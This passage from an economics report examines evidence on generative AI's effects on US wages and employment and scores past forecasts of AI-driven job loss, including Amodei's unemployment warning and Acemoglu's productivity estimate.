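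The timing is a reason for caution, because output and employment began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston attribute this early rise to tools such as GitHub Copilot and the writing assistant Jasper, but few firms used such tools in 2021, and demand for technical and office staff was booming for other reasons. Their regression removes changes that affect a whole state or industry, but not a boom that favoured the local industries with the most programmers. In most states the payroll records also count bonuses and exercised share options, so rising technology share prices could have increased total pay.

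### Can the results be reconciled?

Average pay can rise in exposed industries while exposed occupations within them fall behind. Suppose half the staff of a highly exposed local industry work in exposed occupations and get a 2 percent raise, while the other half get 6 percent. If both halves earned the same at first, average pay rises by 4 percent. Suppose also that pay in the same industry rises by 3 percent in other states. Johnston and Makridis's comparison across states would then show a gain of 1 percentage point, and Azar and colleagues' comparison across occupations would show a loss of 4 percentage points.

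One of Johnston and Makridis's own results also suggests this. Where AI can do tasks independently, employment did not change significantly and total pay fell slightly.

The choice of comparison group does not explain why Azar and colleagues' results differ from those in the ADP data, since both compare occupations. Firm size does not explain it either, because ADP's sample contains mostly larger firms, where Azar and colleagues found the biggest declines. The two datasets may be consistent for existing staff, whose pay could have grown a few percent less in exposed jobs. They conflict for new hires, because a fall in starting pay of around 10 percent should be visible in payroll records.

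ADP's records contain actual salaries, so they are better evidence of what new hires earn. However, the ADP analysis compares average pay across all sectors, without Azar and colleagues' controls. Running their regression on ADP's new hires in the same industries would show whether the method or the pay data caused the difference in results.

### What Danish wage-setting implies

AI's effects on pay may differ between countries because employers and workers set pay in different ways. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on the earnings of Danish chatbot users. Makridis and Johnston object that collective agreements limit how far pay can adjust in Denmark, where they cover about 82 percent of workers, compared with about 12 percent in the United States.

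The objection that pay adjusts too slowly to show an effect is weaker than it sounds. Most workers in the 11 occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied negotiate with their employer every year, so they could renegotiate their pay about twice between ChatGPT's release and the end of 2024. Collective agreements can allow this by setting only minimum pay. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no significant effect in the occupations where pay is most flexible, though estimates for single occupations are less precise.

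A greater limitation is that they compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation. If an agreement gives all accountants the same raise, the two groups' pay will not diverge, even if AI made that raise smaller. The same can happen without collective agreements, because employers that compete for the same accountants have to pay similar wages whether or not they use AI. The Danish result is strong evidence that using a chatbot did not change people's pay relative to their colleagues, but it provides little evidence on whether AI changed wages across their occupation.

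In Azar and colleagues' data, new hires who list generative AI skills on their profiles start on about 8 to 9 percent more than comparable workers in the same occupation, firm and city. But starting pay fell in jobs where those skills became more common.

### Data that would settle the question

The most useful data would show total pay, including bonuses and shares, for the same people over many years. An economist could compare the earnings up to 2026 of everyone who worked as a paralegal in 2022 with those of people who had jobs less exposed to AI. The comparison should include people who changed employer, to capture the raises that workers lose when fewer of them can move. It should also count people without work as earning nothing. In the United States, tax records contain earnings but not detailed occupations, so researchers would have to link them to surveys or payroll data that include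 occupations.

Such records would not help with people who had no job in 2022, including most recent graduates. For them, economists need data on the pay that employers offer recruits for the same job title, level and place each year, including offers that applicants turn down. If offers for jobs exposed to AI fell while the earnings of existing staff held steady, pay would be adjusting slowly, starting with recruits. If neither fell, employers would have responded to AI mainly by changing how many people they hire.

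## From relative changes to the whole economy

Most estimates of AI's effect on jobs are relative, meaning that they compare one group with another, whereas forecasts of mass unemployment concern the total number of jobs. Economists cannot work out that total from the gap between two groups.

Suppose that an economy has 100 exposed jobs and 100 other jobs, and that neither number would have changed without AI. The table shows two ways AI could produce the same gap.

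| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap | Total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Exposed jobs fall by 10% | 90 | 100 | −10 points | 190 |
| Other jobs grow by 10% | 100 | 110 | −10 points | 210 |

AI destroys ten jobs in one case and creates ten in the other, but difference-in-differences gives −10 points both times. With all effects in percent, the relationship is

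aggregate effect = effect on the comparison group + exposed share of employment × gap

If exposed jobs fall by 10 percent and other jobs don't change, the aggregate effect is 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5 percent. If other jobs grow by 10 percent and exposed jobs don't change, it is 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = +5 percent. Economists can estimate the gap between the two groups and look up the exposed share, but the usual design assumes that the effect on the comparison group, the first term in each sum, is zero.

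Measuring AI's effect on total employment also requires a counterfactual. If both groups would have grown by 10 percent without AI, there would have been 220 jobs, so the 210 in the table's last row would mean a loss of ten.

### How AI affects less exposed jobs

AI can affect the comparison group through several kinds of spillover. In the simplest, people who lose exposed jobs take less exposed ones, which widens the employment gap between the two kinds of job without changing total employment.

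Cheaper services can also raise demand for other goods and services. If AI halves the price of preparing a tax return, households can spend the savings on restaurant meals, and restaurants will need more staff. Makridis and Johnston describe a regional version of this effect, in which more productive software engineers attract firms to an area, and those firms also need people in jobs less exposed to AI.

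Investment in AI also creates jobs. Data centres need electricians and construction workers, whose occupations have low exposure scores. Hiring them raises employment in the comparison group, which widens the gap between more and less exposed occupations. A researcher who interpreted the wider gap as job losses would therefore overstate how many jobs AI had eliminated. Many of the data centre jobs will end when construction does.

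Some spillovers reduce employment. People who lose office jobs spend less in shops and restaurants, which may then cut staff. Employment then falls in both groups, so the gap between them understates the total loss.

Makridis and Johnston argue that studies of single occupations miss gains from AI, and that comparing local industries captures more of them because it includes new firms and moves between firms. They found employment gains in states where workers had changed jobs often before the pandemic, and practically no effect in states with low turnover. They conclude that AI creates jobs only where workers can move easily. But the same pattern would appear if exposed industries were only taking workers from other industries, and the study does not track moves between sectors. Their estimate includes more spillovers than a comparison of occupations does, but it is still relative, because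 it leaves out anything that affects a whole state or industry.

### What the aggregate figures could miss

In the ADP payroll sample, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026. The early-career gap hardly affects these totals, because young workers in highly exposed jobs make up only about 4 percent of the sample.

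These figures are compatible with a substantial loss of jobs. On the dashboard described in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the most exposed fifth of occupations contains 38 percent of workers. If the same share applies here, employment in the other occupations grew by about 7.2 percent, about 3.2 points more than in the most exposed fifth. If AI caused that whole gap and had no effect on the other occupations, it reduced total employment by 0.38 × 3.2, or about 1.2 percent. One percent of American employment is roughly 1.6 million jobs. This calculation is not an estimate for the country, because it covers only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, which grew faster than the national average. It shows how large a loss could occur even while employment grew by 6 percent.

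Employment growth has slowed in both the most and the least exposed occupations. From November 2022 to April 2026, employment grew by an average of 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 percent in the least exposed. For the year to June 2026, ADP Research reported a fall of 0.2 percent in the most exposed and a rise of 0.6 percent in the least exposed. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that growth in the year to July was 0.1 percent and 1.1 percent respectively. Both groups have lost about a point of growth, while the gap between them has stayed close to 1 point a year. A weaker economy is the obvious explanation for the shared slowdown, but the figures would look the same if AI had slowed hiring in both groups.

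The Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, instead measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. It uses a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the changes in each occupation's share of employment, ignoring plus and minus signs. Suppose an economy has only clerks and nurses, and clerks fall from 30 to 25 percent of workers while nurses rise from 70 to 75. The index is (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5, so 5 percent of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

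Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, which summarises the Budget Lab's first report, says the labour market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The occupational mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* reports that the Budget Lab's researchers called this "not a large difference" and noted that the faster change began before AI was in wide use. Brookings' research review says the recent pace was close to the pace after 1984, when computers spread through offices, and after 1996, when the commercial internet spread. The mix changed faster in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s, as workers left farming for factories and later for offices.

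The index would show a rapid collapse of office work, but it would barely move with smaller losses. If exposed occupations employ half of all workers and lose 2 percent of their jobs, total employment falls by 1 percent and the index moves by only about half a point. The index would not move at all if every occupation shrank by 10 percent, or if employers replaced young programmers with older ones.

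Unemployment rates are a third source of evidence. In their study for the Economic Innovation Group (2025), Eckhardt and Goldschlag compared workers by their exposure to AI and found similar results with five exposure measures. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, extends their series into 2026. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

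If the survey covers about 12,000 people in each fifth and 4 percent of them are unemployed, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between the two increases in unemployment is about 0.7 percentage points. Unemployment could then have risen by up to 0.6 points more among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed, which would be roughly 200,000 people. The comparison could miss far more people for other reasons. Unemployment figures don't count people who leave an exposed job for a worse one or who stop looking for work. Displaced workers may also compete for less exposed jobs and raise unemployment there, which would hide AI's effect by spreading it across both groups.

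The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks twelve indicators of a much more extreme outcome, explosive economic growth in which machines take over most production. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. One of those two is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, but it was already rising long before generative AI. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, has not changed noticeably.

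Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, concluded from evidence of this kind that AI's effect on total employment was probably small. That is reasonable, because if AI had eliminated 10 percent of American jobs, something else would have had to create nearly as many at the same time. But a loss or gain of 1 percent would fit all of these series.

### Counting the jobs that companies blame on AI

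Another approach is to count the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. This gives a number of jobs directly, without a comparison group, but its accuracy depends on whether companies know and disclose why they cut staff.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Brookings points out that investors and boards keep asking executives how they will use AI to save money. Blaming AI for layoffs lets a chief executive look forward-thinking and avoid admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic, which would look careless. By June 2026, companies were blaming AI for more job cuts than any other cause, according to press coverage that SIEPR cites. SIEPR also cites reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suspects technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and that the investor Marc Andreessen considers AI an excuse for cutting staff at overstaffed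 companies. Both men have a financial interest in AI and might prefer that the public not blame it for unemployment.

Even an honest attribution of job cuts to AI can be ambiguous. According to SIEPR, some companies appear to have cut staff to free up cash for investment in AI. Those workers lost their jobs because of AI spending, but AI did not take over their work, so a count that includes them measures more than displacement.

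Counts of layoffs also miss hires that companies never made, which account for most of the decline in young people's employment in the payroll and census studies. SIEPR reports that human resources executives told researchers AI's effects were more visible in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals. A layoff count can be too high because companies exaggerate, but it can also be too low because it omits these missing hires, and nobody knows which error is larger. It also does not subtract the jobs that AI created or show how many of the people laid off soon found other work.

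The Census Bureau's survey asks firms whether AI has increased or decreased their employment. Only about 5 percent of firms reported any effect, and about half of these reported an increase. In principle, the answers can include workers whom firms would otherwise have hired. But the survey counts firms rather than jobs, so these figures don't show the net effect on employment. If the firms reporting a decrease employed a tenth of all workers and had cut a tenth of their staff, they would have eliminated 1 percent of American jobs, while the firms reporting an increase might each have added only two or three people.

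Unemployment insurance claims record people who lost work, so they do not depend on companies' explanations. Hyman and colleagues (2026), cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence in California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. But claims do not show whether AI was the reason, so researchers again have to compare more and less exposed workers, which gives only a relative result. California also has an unusually large technology industry, so a national total cannot be calculated from the study.

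### What official statistics lack

The US government already collects most of the information economists need, but in separate places. The table is based on Goldschlag's description of federal surveys.

| Official source | Asks about AI use | Records occupation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | yes | no | every two weeks |
| Annual Business Survey | in some years | no | about two years late |
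| Current Population Survey | no | yes | monthly |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | no | yes | annual |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | no | no | about three quarters late |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey | no | no | monthly |

None of them shows what happened to workers in a given occupation at firms that use AI. The answers about AI use also depend on how the question is worded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stoped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Only 10 to 15 percent of the firms the bureau contacts respond.

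The most valuable of Goldschlag's eleven recommendations is probably to add occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which come from the unemployment insurance records of millions of workers. Tucker's census study had to compare industries because these data don't include occupations. The government could take occupations from federal tax returns, on which people write what they do for a living, or states could require employers to report them, as Washington state has begun to do. Agencies would have to match and classify a lot of free text to use the tax returns, and dozens of states would have to agree on a common format for employer reports.

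Goldschlag also recommends linking these records to firms' survey answers about AI. Researchers could then compare young accountants at firms that use AI with those at firms that do not. They would have a national sample and would not have to guess from job advertisements which firms use AI. AI companies could supply records of which businesses buy their services, and government statisticians could match those records to employment data under existing privacy rules. Chandar suggests measuring how much a firm uses AI, for example by its spending, its number of users or the amount of text its AI systems process, because a yes-or-no question cannot distinguish a firm with one occasional user from a firm with a fully automated department.

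Goldschlag proposes using the National Directory of New Hires to get faster figures. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, so the directory could show a fall in hiring months before the quarterly data do. Other proposals would track new AI businesses, because studies of existing firms miss their jobs, and link university records to employment records so that researchers can track whether graduates have jobs.

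A bipartisan group of US senators has asked the statistical agencies to count the hires, job postings and layoffs that result directly from businesses' use of AI. Goldschlag supports adding such questions to the monthly survey of job openings, but expects the answers to become less reliable over time. Managers at a firm that has just bought a chatbot may know whether they cancelled a vacancy because of it, but once the firm has reorganised departments and launched new products around AI, they can no longer tell which jobs exist because of the technology. The questions would therefore be most useful if the agencies added them soon.

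Better records would also let economists measure some spillovers directly. If the data followed workers between occupations, researchers could see how many people who left exposed jobs moved into less exposed ones, how many stopped working, and what happened to their pay. Jobs that arise because AI made a service cheaper are harder to trace, since neither the restaurant owner who hires another cook nor the cook would know that AI was the reason. To estimate those, economists need a model of how prices, spending and employment affect one another across the whole economy, which they could test against the linked records.

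## How forecasts of job loss have fared

Economists cannot yet say how AI has changed total employment, but people have been forecasting the change for more than a decade, and the dates of some forecasts have passed. Economists can check a forecast only if it specifies the workers, the outcome, the size of the change, the date and the comparison. For example, anyone with the official figures could check a forecast that in June 2028 American employers will have 20 percent fewer paralegals than if the occupation had grown since 2026 as fast as the occupations least exposed to AI.

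### Jobs that could go and jobs that went

Several of the best-known numbers describe only what could happen to jobs. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder estimated that roughly a quarter of American jobs were "offshorable", meaning that people abroad could do them. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate. Blinder had not said how many would move or when, so the growth contradicts his estimate only if it is read as a forecast of losses.

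In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation within "perhaps a decade or two". With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. The 47 percent is the share of people who worked in occupations that the model gave more than a 70 percent probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne did not account for whether automation would be profitable, how fast employers would adopt it or whether demand would grow.

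More Americans were in work in 2023, halfway through the two decades Frey and Osborne considered, than in 2013. That rules out the popular reading of their estimate, that half of all jobs would soon be gone. The estimate will be hard to score even in 2033, because they did not say how to tell whether an occupation had become automatable. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, still call Frey and Osborne's study the standard baseline for classifying occupations by exposure to computerisation, a more modest use than predicting job losses.

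Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that the equivalent of about 300 million full-time jobs worldwide were exposed to automation. If AI can do a quarter of the work in each of four jobs, that counts as one full-time job, even though AI cannot replace any of the four workers. The estimate does not include a date or the number of people who would be out of work. A technology blog, Smart AI Trends (2026), still includes it in a chart headed "AI Labor Displacement".

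In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton now admits his prediction about the job was wrong. AI has made radiologists more productive without eliminating their jobs. Hinton mistakenly inferred the number of jobs from how well a machine does one task.

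The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes more precise forecasts, projecting employment in every occupation ten years ahead. Its projections have usually been right about which occupations would grow or shrink, but they have added little to a straight-line extrapolation of past trends. Suppose an occupation shrank from 100,000 workers to 90,000 over ten years. Extending that trend gives 80,000 a decade later. If the official projection is 81,000 and the true number is 79,000, the forecasters correctly predicted a decline but were no more accurate than the extrapolation.

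Forecasts about AI need the same comparison. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists ranked 43 groups of occupations by expected growth from 2025 to 2030. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that a majority expected employment to fall among general and keyboard clerks and customer service clerks. This can be tested, but some clerical jobs were disappearing decades before chatbots, so only a fall clearly faster than that trend would support a forecast about AI.

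### Ten percent unemployment, in people

The most quoted forecast whose period has not yet ended comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In May 2025 he warned that within one to five years, AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). He also described a future in which the economy grows at 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". He attached no probability to either scenario, and no outcome can disprove a claim that something "could" happen, so the warning can be scored only if it is treated as a prediction.

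The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarises the survey by Karger and colleagues, equates one percentage point of American labour force participation with 2.76 million people. That implies 276 million adults, of whom 62.6 percent, or about 173 million, are working or looking for work. At 10 percent unemployment, about 17 million people would be unemployed, and at 20 percent, about 35 million. The official rate for November 2026 was 4.0 percent, or about 7 million people.

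Amodei's forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was far below 10 percent in May 2026, so the earliest version of the forecast has failed, but unemployment could still reach 10 percent by May 2030. That would require the number of unemployed people to grow by about 10 million in three and a half years, or roughly 250,000 a month. This is possible, since unemployment rose from 5 to 10 percent in about two years during the recession of 2007 to 2009. But another financial crisis could have the same effect without AI, so the forecast has to be judged against an estimate of unemployment in the absence of AI.

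The forecast about entry-level jobs is harder to score because there is no official count of them. A rough substitute is employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. In the ADP payroll sample, it fell by 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, leaving it 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed jobs. If AI caused that entire gap, which is doubtful, and the gap keeps widening at the same rate, employment in May 2030 would be about 36 percent lower than without AI. Even measured from November 2022, two and a half years before Amodei spoke, the loss would have to speed up to reach half by then.

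The two parts of the forecast also differ greatly in size. Young workers in highly exposed jobs make up about 4 percent of the ADP sample, or about 6.4 million people if the share is the same nationally. If half of them lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by less than 2 percentage points, to about 6 percent. Some entry-level jobs are held by people 26 or older, but unemployment of 10 to 20 percent would still require heavy losses among experienced workers, whose employment in exposed occupations has so far grown.

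### What Amodei and Anthropic's economists have said since

Amodei's later statements have varied in how much job loss they imply, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining tenth "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", which would make workers more productive without replacing them. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

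Lichtenberg mentions no new employment data to explain either shift. Commercial motives may have had an influence. IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report on the June essay, cites Business Insider as linking the industry's more upbeat tone that year to planned share sales. The essay focused less on mass unemployment than on how governments should respond, such as by insuring workers against pay cuts and collecting better data. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) likewise begins with the ability to see disruption "as it develops".

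*Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Amodei had warned AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. If he was restating his old forecast, the deadline is still May 2030. If he was making a new one, the deadline is November 2031, and the forecast now covers "some" of these jobs instead of "half". A forecast whose deadline is always five years away can never be proved wrong, so Amodei's should be judged by its original date.

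Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published a different assessment in July 2026. He saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, although hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI had weakened. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. He also made a forecast, which can be checked in July 2027: "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now". He did not define "noticeably", and he added that he meant higher because of AI, so he could attribute a rise to other causes.

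Two months later his team published three scenarios for 2030. Unemployment barely changes in the "modest" scenario, reaches 4.6 percent in the "substantial" one and nearly 12 percent in the "extreme" one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range. White-collar employment falls by about 4 percent in the substantial scenario and by more than 20 percent in the extreme one. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the extreme scenario would probably require both AI systems that improve themselves and rapid adoption by employers.

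The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the actual unemployment rate in 2030 cannot prove the scenarios wrong. Some outside reviewers regarded the extreme case as a thought experiment, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. The model leaves out recessions, advances in robotics and the possibility that people who lose their jobs will spend less, causing others to lose theirs. If displacement is large, omitting that last effect makes the unemployment figures too low.

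### Acemoglu's forecast of a small effect

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, is the best-known forecaster of small effects from AI. In 2024 he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity over ten years, or 0.7 percent in total. He reasoned that most of the tasks AI could affect are of low value, hard to automate reliably, or both. Other economists expect far more. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Aghion and Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year.

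Acemoglu's and Amodei's forecasts could both come true, though Humlum and Vestergaard contrast them to show how far apart expectations are. Acemoglu's forecast is about output. If a company replaces a clerk who costs $50,000 a year with software that costs $48,000, it gains very little productivity, but the clerk still loses the job. Acemoglu also expects workers' share of income to fall.

Nobody can observe an effect of 0.07 points directly, because productivity growth varies by much more than that from year to year. The surveys that Meng and Chen used allow a rough check. In them, American workers reported that generative AI saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers turned all of that time into extra output, and labour accounts for about 60 percent of costs, productivity would already be 0.8 to 1.3 percent higher, which is more than Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade.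 But official productivity growth has not changed noticeably, and workers may overestimate their savings or use the time for things that add little to output. The forecast runs until about 2034, and it is probably too low if the workers are right.

### What surveyed experts expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists at AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public about AI and the economy. They described three possible levels of AI capability in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses all paralegals, clerical workers, customer service agents and freelance software engineers.

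On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the scenario doesn't happen, the economists' average forecast will score 0.14² = 0.02. If it does, the forecast will score 0.86² = 0.74, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would score. One question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but the survey contains many.

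Even assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected labour force participation to fall only from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline by 2050, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Amodei's lower figure implies roughly that many additional unemployed people by 2030.

Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long run came less from how fast they expected AI to improve than from what they expected highly capable AI to do to the economy. Two economists can agree that AI will be able to draft any contract by 2030 and still disagree about how many paralegals law firms will employ, so better AI test scores will not resolve the disagreement. Asking the same experts the same questions again would show whether the employment data have changed their minds.

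The table lists the forecasts with deadlines still ahead.

| Forecast | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: unemployment of 10 to 20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0%; earliest date missed |
| Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost | May 2026 to May 2030 | down 11% since November 2022 on a rough measure, cause disputed |
| McCrory: AI does not noticeably raise unemployment | July 2027 | correct so far |
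| Economists: participation of 59.1% if AI progress is rapid | 2030 | open, and void if progress is slower |
| Acemoglu: 0.07 points a year of extra productivity growth | about 2034 | too small to observe directly |

### Researchers who changed their minds

Chandar, an economist who worked on the ADP payroll study, described in October 2025 how his view had changed. Before that study, he had worked with the Current Population Survey and thought AI was having "at most a minimal impact" on the labour market, though he was very unsure about young workers. He concluded from the payroll records that AI may have contributed meaningfully to the slowdown in entry-level hiring. He was struck that employment fell in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks but not in those where they use it as an aid. He still thought the effect on total employment was small.

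Chandar advised readers to update their views in proportion to how convincing they found the evidence. By that standard, someone who changed their view as much as he did in 2025 should probably have reversed part of that change in 2026, when the within-firm estimate for the most exposed occupations shrank by more than half.

Humlum and Vestergaard have changed the emphasis of their Danish study more than its findings. They first circulated it as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, still finds effects on earnings and hours close to zero, but it gives more attention to new tasks and moves between occupations. They now write that technology reshapes work "well before it surfaces in earnings or hours". Their data support the claim that technology reshapes work, but a near-zero estimate after two years cannot show that larger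 effects on earnings or hours will follow.

Many economists responded to the two studies' differing findings by asking narrower questions. In a mid-2026 review, SIEPR judged AI's effect on total employment to be small. It considered AI a plausible cause of young people's losses from 2024 onwards, but not of the fall in hiring in 2022.

### Capability forecasts were too low

Unlike forecasts of job loss, forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had expected AI to solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics,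 such as a Millennium problem, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the median forecast for several 2025 AI benchmarks was close to the actual result. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasters looking one year ahead were generally accurate, but those looking further ahead did not anticipate the acceleration in AI progress.

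Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would be used. Todd reports that most expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7 percent. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now. Although they underestimated the technology, they made better forecasts about jobs than people who expected rapid progress and inferred mass unemployment from it.

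Todd estimates that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about AI capabilities, since what they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Tripling Amodei's five years, to match the upper end of that range, would move his latest deadline to 2040. But there is no reason to expect employment to lag behind forecasts by the same factor as test scores, because employment depends on what employers and customers do.

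### Wrong, or only early?

New technologies normally take time to affect the economy. SIEPR notes that firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the economic returns were not measurable until the late 1990s, after companies had bought new software, retrained staff and reorganised. On that timetable, an effect of chatbots on total employment in 2026 would be surprisingly early.

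This defence creates a problem for anyone who predicted rapid displacement. AI improved faster than most people expected, and workers adopted it faster too. If job losses followed directly from capability, they should have come earlier than forecast. They did not, which is evidence against the assumed link. The displacement forecasts were wrong about how quickly employers replace people, even if they turn out to be right about the eventual outcome.

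The link could still be real but uneven. McCrory notes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's database. If people keep their jobs as long as they are needed for the last tenth of the work, employment could hold up for years and then fall quickly once AI can do that too. Small losses today would then be a poor guide to later ones. But the occupations closest to full automation should lose jobs first, and software development is among the most exposed. According to SIEPR, employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing in mid-2026, though more slowly than before, and over the previous year job advertisements for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations.

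How much the evidence so far should change someone's mind depends on how sudden they think displacement would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gave a 20 percent chance to AI causing unemployment of 10 percent by May 2030. If that were coming, they think there would be a 50 percent chance of still seeing unemployment near 4 percent in late 2026, because the rise could come late. Otherwise they put the chance at 90 percent. After seeing the actual rate, their estimate should be

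(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 12 percent

The forecast has become less likely but is far from refuted. If unemployment is still near 4 percent in late 2028, the 50 percent in the formula should drop to perhaps 10 percent, because little time would remain. The estimate would then fall to about 3 percent.
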